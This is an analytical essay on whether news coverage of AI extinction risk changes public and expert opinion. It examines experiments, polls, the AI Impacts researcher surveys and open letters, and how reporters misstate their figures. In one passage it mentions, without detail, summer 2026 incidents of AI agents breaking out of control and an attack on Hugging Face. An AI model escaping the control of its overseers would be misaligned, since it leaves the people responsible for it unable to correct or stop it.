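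- her awareness, meaning whether it occurs to her at all that AI could cause human extinction
- her worry, meaning how concerned she says she is
- the probability she would give to a catastrophe
- the priority she gives to AI over other issues, such as prices or health care
- her willingness to act, for example by signing a petition or changing her vote
- the date by which she expects AGI, or a disaster, to arrive

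A reader who has just heard of AI risk may decide that it is negligible, and one who raises her estimate of the risk from 1% to 5% may still base her vote on food prices.

None of the experiments described below measured expected dates. Their questions covered a fixed period, such as the next ten or hundred years, or specified no period. So nobody has shown whether the January 2026 headlines about Daniel Kokotajlo's delayed forecast made readers think they had more time. The trend effect suggests that some readers would expect further delays, but psychologists found it with changing probabilities, not changing dates. Polls don't help much either. The statistics site Our World in Data tracks a recurring YouGov question about whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence, not about when.

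### The distraction hypothesis

According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of existential risk draws concern away from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists from the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance.

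One group of participants read five headlines about existential risks, each with a short lead text. A second group read five about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

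Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the reported differences between the group that read about existential risks and the control group. An asterisk marks results that were still statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

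| Rating | Study 1: February 2024, 3,000 Americans | Study 2: May 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Study 3: June 2024, 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
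| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. If headlines had no effect, 69 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four statistically significant results by chance.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing it. The effect was a modest 0.28 points on a five-point scale, as if 28 in every 100 people had moved up one point and the rest had not changed their rating.

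Six of the seven numbers in the last four rows are positive, whereas most would be negative if the distraction hypothesis were right. Most of the positive numbers are too small to distinguish from zero. The one negative number is a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred. That fall narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not reappear in the larger Study 3. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

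That is good evidence against the hypothesis about what individual readers think. Its weak point is the capability question, which produced all three significant results. Hoes and Gilardi asked people how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a harm, but realized after Study 1 that people might be confusing how likely a harm was with how bad it would be.

Critics of extinction talk often have in mind a different kind of distraction, competition for limited news space and lawmakers' time. A survey participant can give high ratings to both biased software and human extinction, but an editor with one front page or a legislator with one hearing to schedule has to choose. Extinction stories could therefore crowd out stories about biased software even if every reader still cared about both, and a survey of readers would not detect it.

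### What five headlines can show

Hoes and Gilardi had participants read for a few minutes and measured the effect immediately afterwards. They did not ask the participants again a week later, so the effect of 0.28 could have grown, shrunk or disappeared by then. Outside an experiment, people may see the same warning every day for weeks or hear it from a friend they trust, which could have a larger effect. They may also scroll past it or forget it within days.

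By February 2024, the control group had lived through more than a year of heavy AI coverage since ChatGPT's launch, so the experiment measured the effect of five extra headlines. A small effect might mean that such headlines persuade few people, or that they had already persuaded most of the people they could.

The experiments varied the kind of risk but not who gave the warning, so they can't show whether a warning from Geoffrey Hinton is more persuasive than the same words from a stranger. The conversion experiment with Mark Lynas did concern a named speaker, but it was about GM food.

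### Real news items, before and after

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that wants more people to know about such risks, showed each of 350 Americans one of seven real news articles or videos, with 50 people per item. Before and after, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century, estimated the probability that AI would cause it, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

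| Item | People who newly listed AI or moved it up | Rise in average probability (points) | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on AI "going rogue" | 52% | About 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Time, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Time, article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | Not given | About 4 | 1.3 |
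| Fox News, article on Hinton's "not inconceivable" remark | About 30% | About 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News, video of the White House's response | About 30% | About 8 | 0.7 |

Yudkowsky's demand for a worldwide halt raised people's estimates the most. The article by Barten, who founded the Observatory, was among the least effective at raising them, which suggests that the organization didn't skew the results in its own favor.

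These increases look much larger than those in the Zurich experiments, but there was no control group. Participants answered the same questions twice in one sitting, and in between they read or watched something about the dangers of AI. That would naturally bring AI to mind when they listed causes of extinction the second time. Some may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets have more effect, since over 80% of participants had some trust in the Economist, CNBC, CNN or Time, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But the items also differed in length, speaker and argument. With 50 people per item, a rough calculation puts the gap between 48% and 30% just short of statistical significance. The Fox video raised people's estimates about as much as the Economist item did.

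A talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 gave people much longer to consider the arguments. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues, before the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys before and after. Kestin and Soares (2026) reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares co-wrote the study of his own talk.

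The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the "40–60%" range to the next one up. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

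People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. This fits the idea that a warning has the most effect the first time someone hears it, though ten experts are too few to show much.

Kestin and Soares acknowledged that the audience had chosen to attend a talk with a provocative title, and that some people may have felt pressure to give higher answers afterwards. Before the talk began, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of respondents in a 2023 national poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. This survey had no control group either, so it can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of spending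 an hour thinking about human extinction.

### Which warnings people find compelling

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared 18 short messages about AI by asking 1,063 Americans which would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey ran on 20 and 21 October 2025 and included three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

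The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets. Respondents saw each message about three times on average. A message scores well if people pick it as most compelling more often than as least compelling. This method keeps respondents from calling every message "very compelling".

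Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. The abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but it ranked last or second-to-last for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method ranks messages against each other, so some theme had to come last, even if all 18 messages would have moved people. Respondents also did not sign anything, and they may be poor judges of what would make them sign. With only three messages per theme, one badly chosen sentence can lower a theme's average substantially. This happened to mental health, whose score rises to about zero when a line about a chatbot therapist is excluded.

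Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction is a real danger and want rules to prevent it. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children because they expect this to produce safety testing and audits that would also help with the larger risk. They attribute the poor result to people's tendency to avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a disaster unlike anything in their own lives. They admit that nobody has tested these explanations on AI messages.

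The result is compatible with the Zurich experiments, because headlines about extinction can make people rate the danger higher without making them want to call their senator.

### Polls that repeat the same question

Pollsters have often asked about AI since 2023, but few have repeated a question word for word. Comparing answers to different questions can suggest a trend that doesn't exist. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported 64% from an AP-NORC poll. Because the two pollsters asked different questions, the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that Americans had become less concerned.

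Four organizations provide better evidence:

- The Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, as McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report.
- Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives results from its surveys with Bentley University on whether AI does more harm than good.
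- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a similar question about people's day-to-day lives. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* gives the earlier figures.
- In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In November YouGov put the same question to 1,989.

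| Pollster | Answer | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | More concerned than excited | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023) |

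Gallup's 2026 figure is much lower than Quinnipiac's mainly because Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, an answer 52% chose.

The share of adults who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT arrived and coverage of AI multiplied. It then hardly changed for three years, although the coverage continued. Within that steady total, the share rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

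YouGov polled people once before and once after Hinton left Google and many AI leaders signed the May 2023 public statement on extinction. Stated concern about extinction did not rise between the two polls and may have fallen slightly. This is weaker evidence against an effect of coverage than it seems, because the first poll took place only days after Yudkowsky's article in Time, when the subject was already in the news.

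Awareness did rise in 2023. YouGov (2023) had been asking Britons since 2016 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Only 5% chose robots or AI at first, but in 2023 the figure jumped ten points, which YouGov linked to the headlines. The Observatory found a similar increase in the share of Americans who listed AI unprompted before seeing any news item, from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023. It described this as growth of 178%, but the share had grown by 78%. What happened in 2023 fits fairly well with the old finding that the press influences which subjects people think about more than their opinions on them.

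When the Observatory repeated its question, 15% of respondents counted as aware of the risk in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the summer of 2026, a few weeks before Coxon resigned. The title of the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* claims too much, because the sample was only about 300 English-speaking users of a paid survey site. The survey also counts people as unaware if they know about the risk but consider nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more likely. The Observatory does warn in the text that the 34% isn't very meaningful by itself. The ten-point rise since December is more convincing because it is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of that size.

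The most consistent trend in these polls is growing pessimism about jobs. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% to 71% in Pew's surveys. It rose from 73% to 79% in a year in Gallup's, and from 56% to 70% in eleven months in Quinnipiac's (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of workers worried about technology making their own jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Public fear of AI has grown, but much of the growth is about job losses, which were not the subject of Coxon's warning.

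### Before and after September 2026

News coverage in mid-September 2026 gave the impression that the public had suddenly become afraid of AI. Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) eight days after Coxon's resignation. Two days later, Landymore (2026) reported on a Politico poll in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The word "now" implies a change in opinion, which a single poll can't show. "Terrified" also overstates the finding, which was that most Americans believe AI could destroy humanity.

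In the poll Quinnipiac released on 30 September, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but this poll also gave no earlier figure for comparison. On the question it repeated, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives went from 55% in March to 53% in September, a difference chance could easily explain. By that measure, three weeks of alarming coverage and a summer of incidents had no visible effect.

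This may have been the wrong measure. A person can believe that AI might end the world and still expect to benefit from it in the meantime. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18 to 21 September, describes this mixture in its title. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings. So worry about AI's risks probably rose in September, while people's expectations for their own lives stayed about the same. Pew's latest survey took place in June, and its next one should give a better idea of whether the worry lasted.

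### Coverage, incidents and experience

Even a clear rise in September would not show that news coverage caused it. The Observatory attributed the summer's increase in awareness to faster AI progress, to incidents of AI agents breaking out of control, and to the media attention they received. All three happened together. Almost nobody outside the companies saw the attack on Hugging Face firsthand. The public learns about incidents like that only through coverage, so researchers can't use a poll to separate reactions to the event from reactions to how journalists reported it.

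People were also using AI more. Between Quinnipiac's 2025 and 2026 surveys, the share of Americans who had never tried it fell from 33% to 27%, while expectations of harm rose by 11 points. Some people may have become warier because a chatbot gave them bad advice or did part of their job.

It isn't clear whether experience with AI makes people more or less worried about it. In a late 2024 survey reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, 36% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. But in March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 62% of people who had seen AI used but never used it themselves expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 47% of all respondents. People who know AI well may take the risk of extinction more seriously while expecting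 more good in ordinary life. People who were already worried may also avoid AI, which would produce the second result even if experience changed no one's mind.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026 among liberals, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. In coverage up to October 2024, Allaham and colleagues found that existential risk took up a slightly larger share of the articles about AI's harms in right-leaning outlets, the opposite of what one would expect if the amount of coverage explained the difference in concern. The balance may have changed since then. Liberals and conservatives may also hear the same warning but judge it by what politicians they trust say, and President Trump has called fear of AI a hoax.

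To separate these influences, researchers would have to interview the same people before and after a wave of coverage and record what they read and how they use AI. None of the polls above did that.

### Why worried voters rank AI low

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered US voters from late May and early June 2026. In the survey, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

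By subtraction, only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. The other 4% who chose AI did not think extinction was likely, so most voters who chose AI were presumably concerned about something else, such as jobs.

September's coverage did not make AI the public's top concern. In early October, YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) described a public preoccupied with prices. At the end of the month, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, health care and the war with Iran as voters' leading concerns. The war and inflation were also in the news, which may be why AI did not rank as high as agenda-setting research might predict after weeks as a top story.

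The two sets of answers are compatible because people can say they are worried about AI without weighing it against other issues, but they have to choose when asked to name the top issues. If every voter in Jain's survey had considered AI the third most important issue in the country, AI would have scored 0%, so "don't care" is a poor summary of the result.

Timing matters too, because a voter who thinks AI will eventually destroy humanity, perhaps in her grandchildren's time, can reasonably vote on grocery prices this November. She may also see no candidate who would do anything about AI, in which case making it her top issue wouldn't help her choose.

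Some of the stated belief is probably also shallow. Android Central reported an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll in which most Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity one day, while 61% thought it was likely never to surpass human intelligence. A person can hold both views, since a machine less intelligent than humans could still launch a missile. But the second view is hard to reconcile with the danger that Hinton and Yudkowsky describe, and many respondents may never have considered the two questions together.

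People can also fear AI without ranking it as a top issue. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (October 2026) reported that Americans in a Chapman University survey were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change. Those fears are closer to the subjects voters already rank first, so AI may affect elections through those subjects. If a voter names "the economy" as her top issue because she expects a chatbot to take her job, she isn't counted as an AI voter.

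Trippenbach and colleagues think the low priority the public gives AI risk matters because it leaves policy to lobbyists. They point out that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through years of warnings, and that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. They acknowledge that search data are erratic, but this is one of the few signs that a news story led people to look for a remedy.

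People do support remedies when pollsters offer them. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. But agreeing with a proposal in a poll takes a few seconds, and it doesn't measure how many votes a politician would lose by ignoring the proposal.

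## How surveys and open letters are reported, and whether coverage moves experts

When two famous scientists disagree about AI, a reporter can check surveys to see what the rest of the field thinks. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the best-known ones in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In late 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon", so reporters had to keep using the 2023 round.

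### What the researchers answered

Grace, Stewart and colleagues sent the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. They received 2,778 replies, a reported response rate of 15%. For the smaller 2022 round, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 authors from two conferences, and 738 replied (17%).

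Each respondent answered one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all of them also answered a fourth question, for which they imagined machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. The worst outcome was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

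| Question | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| The same, caused by people's inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| The same, caused by AI advances within 100 years | – | – | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |
| An "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% | 2,704 |

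The means are higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers.

The second row shows a higher median for losing control, which is only one of the ways AI could destroy humanity and so can't be more likely than all the ways together. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) suggested that this might be chance, since different people answered each question and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. That was reasonable when the groups had about 150 people each, but the same gap appeared in 2023 with much larger groups. A more likely explanation is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. The median a newspaper reports can therefore double depending on which question it chooses.

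### Half the researchers and a 50% chance

Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. "Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance" is therefore about right for the question on losing control and somewhat high for the others. It would be badly wrong to report that AI researchers put the chance at 50%, because that confuses the share of researchers with the probability they gave.

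Suppose ten researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30 and 80%. Their median is 7.5%, their mean is 15.9%, and only one of the ten thinks catastrophe is more likely than not. A reporter could accurately write that half of them put the risk at 10% or more, or that half put it at 5% or less, which sounds much calmer.

The audience's median answer before Nate Soares's Harvard talk was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median. Kestin and Soares had adapted their question from the first one in the table, but their audience was self-selected.

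Published mistakes about the survey tend to be subtler than confusing half of the respondents with a 50% chance. TIME's *Katja Grace*, a profile of the survey's lead researcher, says AI researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". But in the survey, 70% of respondents thought society should give this research more priority than it does now.

Scholars make such mistakes too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, gives researchers' "mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years" and lists Wikipedia among its sources for the passage. The number is correct, but it is the mean from one of three questions, and the median for that question was 5%. The review also calls the outcome extinction, although the question also covered permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts warns that this shorthand can mislead, because some respondents mentioned outcomes other than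 extinction in their written comments.

Comparing surveys by different teams can create a false trend. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome in a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers. Someone who compared that with the 5% in AI Impacts' 2022 survey could report that experts' fears had more than doubled in three years. But the 2019 team had reworded many questions, including the definition of the machines they asked about, and the median in AI Impacts' 2016 survey was already 5%.

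### Worried, and most worried

A survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by a team at University College London seems to contradict all this. Responsible AI UK published the results under the headline *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The survey asked respondents to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, and only 3% named existential risk.

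A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction can still worry more about something she considers almost certain, as AI Impacts' respondents seem to have done. When they rated eleven possible problems, 86% said false information, such as faked videos, deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other problem. The two surveys are therefore compatible, and only the headline conflicts with the earlier results. A headline saying that extinction is rarely researchers' greatest worry would have been accurate.

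Counting a handful of experts is even less informative. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025) gave their own answers for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. The introduction read, "Three out of five said no." Even if the editors had picked the five at random, that result would be consistent with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of experts in the field saying no. A yes-or-no question also doesn't show how likely each expert thinks the danger is. Someone who puts it at 5% could honestly give either answer. The five experts' detailed reasons are more useful to readers than the count.

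### Who agrees to answer

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys object to the questions as well as the reporting. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist and former president of the main American association for AI researchers, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" point of view, and that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human survival.

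Refusals like his could bias the survey towards alarm. If everyone who didn't answer thought the risk was negligible, the true median would be close to zero. AI Impacts gives good reasons to doubt that the bias is that large. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of people who answered one question finished the survey. People who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very capable machines had the same median as everyone else, 5%, and they are unlikely to have joined to spread a warning. Half the respondents also rated everyday problems such as misinformation before the survey first mentioned extinction.

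The group is defending its own work here and is less generous to its rivals. It points out that the London survey had a response rate of only 4%. This is a fair criticism, but a low response rate alone doesn't show in which direction a survey's results are biased.

Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported on a forecasting survey of 421 people, most of whom had found it through a newsletter and posts on X. Three-quarters of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, while 38% of AI Impacts' respondents put it at 10% or more on a similar question. The 421 volunteers also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the true figure was about 0.6%, which suggests that people who follow AI closely may overestimate how much everyone else does.

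It is also unclear how literally to take an answer of 5%. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates estimated AI's existential risk to be almost a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replies that someone who meant a minute chance would more naturally have typed 0% or 1%. That is plausible for AI researchers, who work with probabilities, but nobody seems to have tested them on a question that includes such examples.

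### The same survey, 2047 or 2116

The 2023 survey made news partly because researchers' timelines had shortened. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, down from 2060 in the 2022 survey. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could take over every *occupation* by 2116, down from 2164.

Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates ought to be close together, and Grace and colleagues could not fully explain why they are almost 70 years apart. Wording also affected answers to the first question. Researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% said in 17 years, while those asked for probabilities at fixed dates gave answers that implied 34 years. Both gaps are larger than the 13-year shift between surveys. The shift is still real, because the team combined both wordings in the same way each time. But a headline that gives 2047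 as the year "experts expect" makes a rough average of inconsistent answers sound precise.

Some of the forecasts already look too slow. The respondents thought AI would need about 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. Three years after the survey, OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematics. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) treated the second possibility as an open question.

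### What the signatories signed

Open letters give reporters a list of famous names, which surveys can't provide. But a signature shows only that a person accepts that letter's text, and the four best-known letters about AI risk contain different requests.

| Letter | What signing it endorsed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training AI more powerful than GPT-4 | How likely a catastrophe is |
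| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Its probability, its date and the remedy |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | When superintelligence could arrive |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development | Whether anyone should slow down now |

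The March 2023 letter included warnings about propaganda and lost jobs as well as losing control of civilization, so someone worried only about propaganda or jobs could sign it. Reporters who described its signatories as people who feared extinction were guessing about many of them.

The May statement says in a single 22-word sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text was meant to make this easier. It did, but the statement was so vague that a scientist who thinks the risk is 1% and one who thinks it is 90% could both sign. The New York Times's headline said industry leaders were warning that AI poses a "risk of extinction",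 which is fair, but readers could not tell from it whether the leaders thought extinction was likely.

Politicians picked up the letter's wording within months. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out in a critical review of the academic literature. They treat the speech as a sign that stories of catastrophe are shaping policy, and fear that this will distract regulators from existing harms. But the speech doesn't show that the letter changed any law, since the Commission had proposed its AI Act two years earlier. Reporters could also now quote the head of the Commission on extinction, though she was only passing on the scientists' judgement.

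In October 2025, coverage of the superintelligence letter often led with Prince Harry and Meghan, who had signed it alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. "Ban" was a reasonable word for a headline, but the letter called for a ban on superintelligence, not AI in general, that would be lifted if two conditions were met.

The July 2026 letter is the best example of press coverage overstating a request. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), initially signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says that society "may need the option to buy time". It asks the US government to support work on the "technical and governance tools" that would make this possible. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, wrote that AI researchers had "begged the US government to slow down AI development", but the letter asks for the means to slow development, not for a slowdown itself.

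Other outlets were more careful. Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, kept the condition, writing that the framework could slow AI development "if risks outpace human oversight". Fortune (2026) explained that the tools would have to verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules.

The published comments of people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* express a range of views. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. A later copy of the letter, with 1,386 names, includes a comment by Ilya Sutskever that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Another signatory, Jasjeet Sekhon, wrote of enormous benefits from a "coming intelligence explosion". None of the three gave a probability of catastrophe. Reporters who wanted to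 know what signatories believed could have started with these comments, which were on the same page as the letter.

### Two experts who read each other

Experts read the news too, and coverage could move them in several ways. They may defer to a famous colleague whose estimate they saw in a headline. Heavy coverage of a product launch may make them think longer about AI's future. A bad experience with a reporter may make them stop giving interviews, which would change the range of opinions other people hear without changing their own.

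Deference can mislead readers even when each expert behaves sensibly. Suppose a famous scientist privately puts the risk at 30% and a little-known colleague puts it at 6%. Both publish their numbers and read each other's. The scientist moves a sixth of the way towards the colleague's estimate, to 26%, while the colleague, who is more impressed, moves halfway, to 18%.

A reader who takes the new numbers for independent opinions will average them and get 22%. The average of the private judgements was 18%. The reader has, without knowing it, given the famous scientist's judgement twice the weight of the colleague's:

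(2/3 × 30%) + (1/3 × 6%) = 22%

The gap between the two experts' estimates has also shrunk from 24 points to 8. A reporter could truthfully write that experts are converging, though neither has learned anything new about AI. Hinton's usual figure already allows for his colleagues' opinions, so some blending of opinions certainly happens.

After Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, several researchers' estimates of the risk were published in quick succession. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) put Evan Hubinger's estimate in a headline on 9 September. The next day, Chivers's story ran under a headline about "top AI pioneers" reaffirming the warning. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* included an estimate of at least 10% from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called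 that figure "ridiculously high". Klainerman lists two more estimates in a footnote. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

These five estimates shouldn't be averaged, because they cover different periods and conditions. They also shouldn't be counted as separate confirmations, since the people who gave them work on similar problems, read many of the same papers, and were speaking during the same news story. But they needn't have copied each other. Paul Christiano, one of the pioneers in Chivers's story, had published detailed and alarming estimates in April 2023, so the resignation can't have caused his fear. Earlier estimates with known dates, like his, are the best way to tell a new opinion from a newly reported one, but few of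 the stories mentioned them.

### Before and after ChatGPT

The two AI Impacts surveys offer a rough test of whether coverage changes the views of experts in general. The first ended in August 2022 and the second ran in October 2023. Between them, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, two open letters appeared, Hinton left Google, and the press published a great deal of frightening news. If such coverage strongly affected researchers, their estimates of the danger should have risen.

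Researchers' estimates of AI risk did not rise between the two surveys. The medians stayed the same on every question that appeared in both. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Over roughly the same period, Pew's polls showed a sharp rise in public concern about AI. Pew asked a different question, but the contrast suggests that the news of 2023 alarmed the public more than it alarmed researchers.

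Researchers' timelines did shorten by the 13 years described above, possibly because of the attention that followed a product launch. Researchers may have read more about AI's abilities in the press, or they may simply have used ChatGPT, as Bengio did before he changed his forecast. Their answers don't distinguish between the two explanations. The surveys also drew on different people, although the journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reports that authors from the four venues added in 2023 answered much like those from the original two.

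Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Exposure to the arguments may have worried the others, or people who were already worried may have sought the arguments out. Either way, the finding concerns knowledge of the field's basic concepts, which is quite different from having seen a headline about doom.

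### Months of argument

In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, tried to get experts to change their minds. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

The tournament's participants hardly converged. At the end, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Excluding the seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%. If months of paid debate moved people so little, a few headlines probably move them even less. But the tournament ended before ChatGPT appeared, when the danger seemed more remote. Experts can also learn from a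 headline, but not from a debate, that someone they admire has changed sides.

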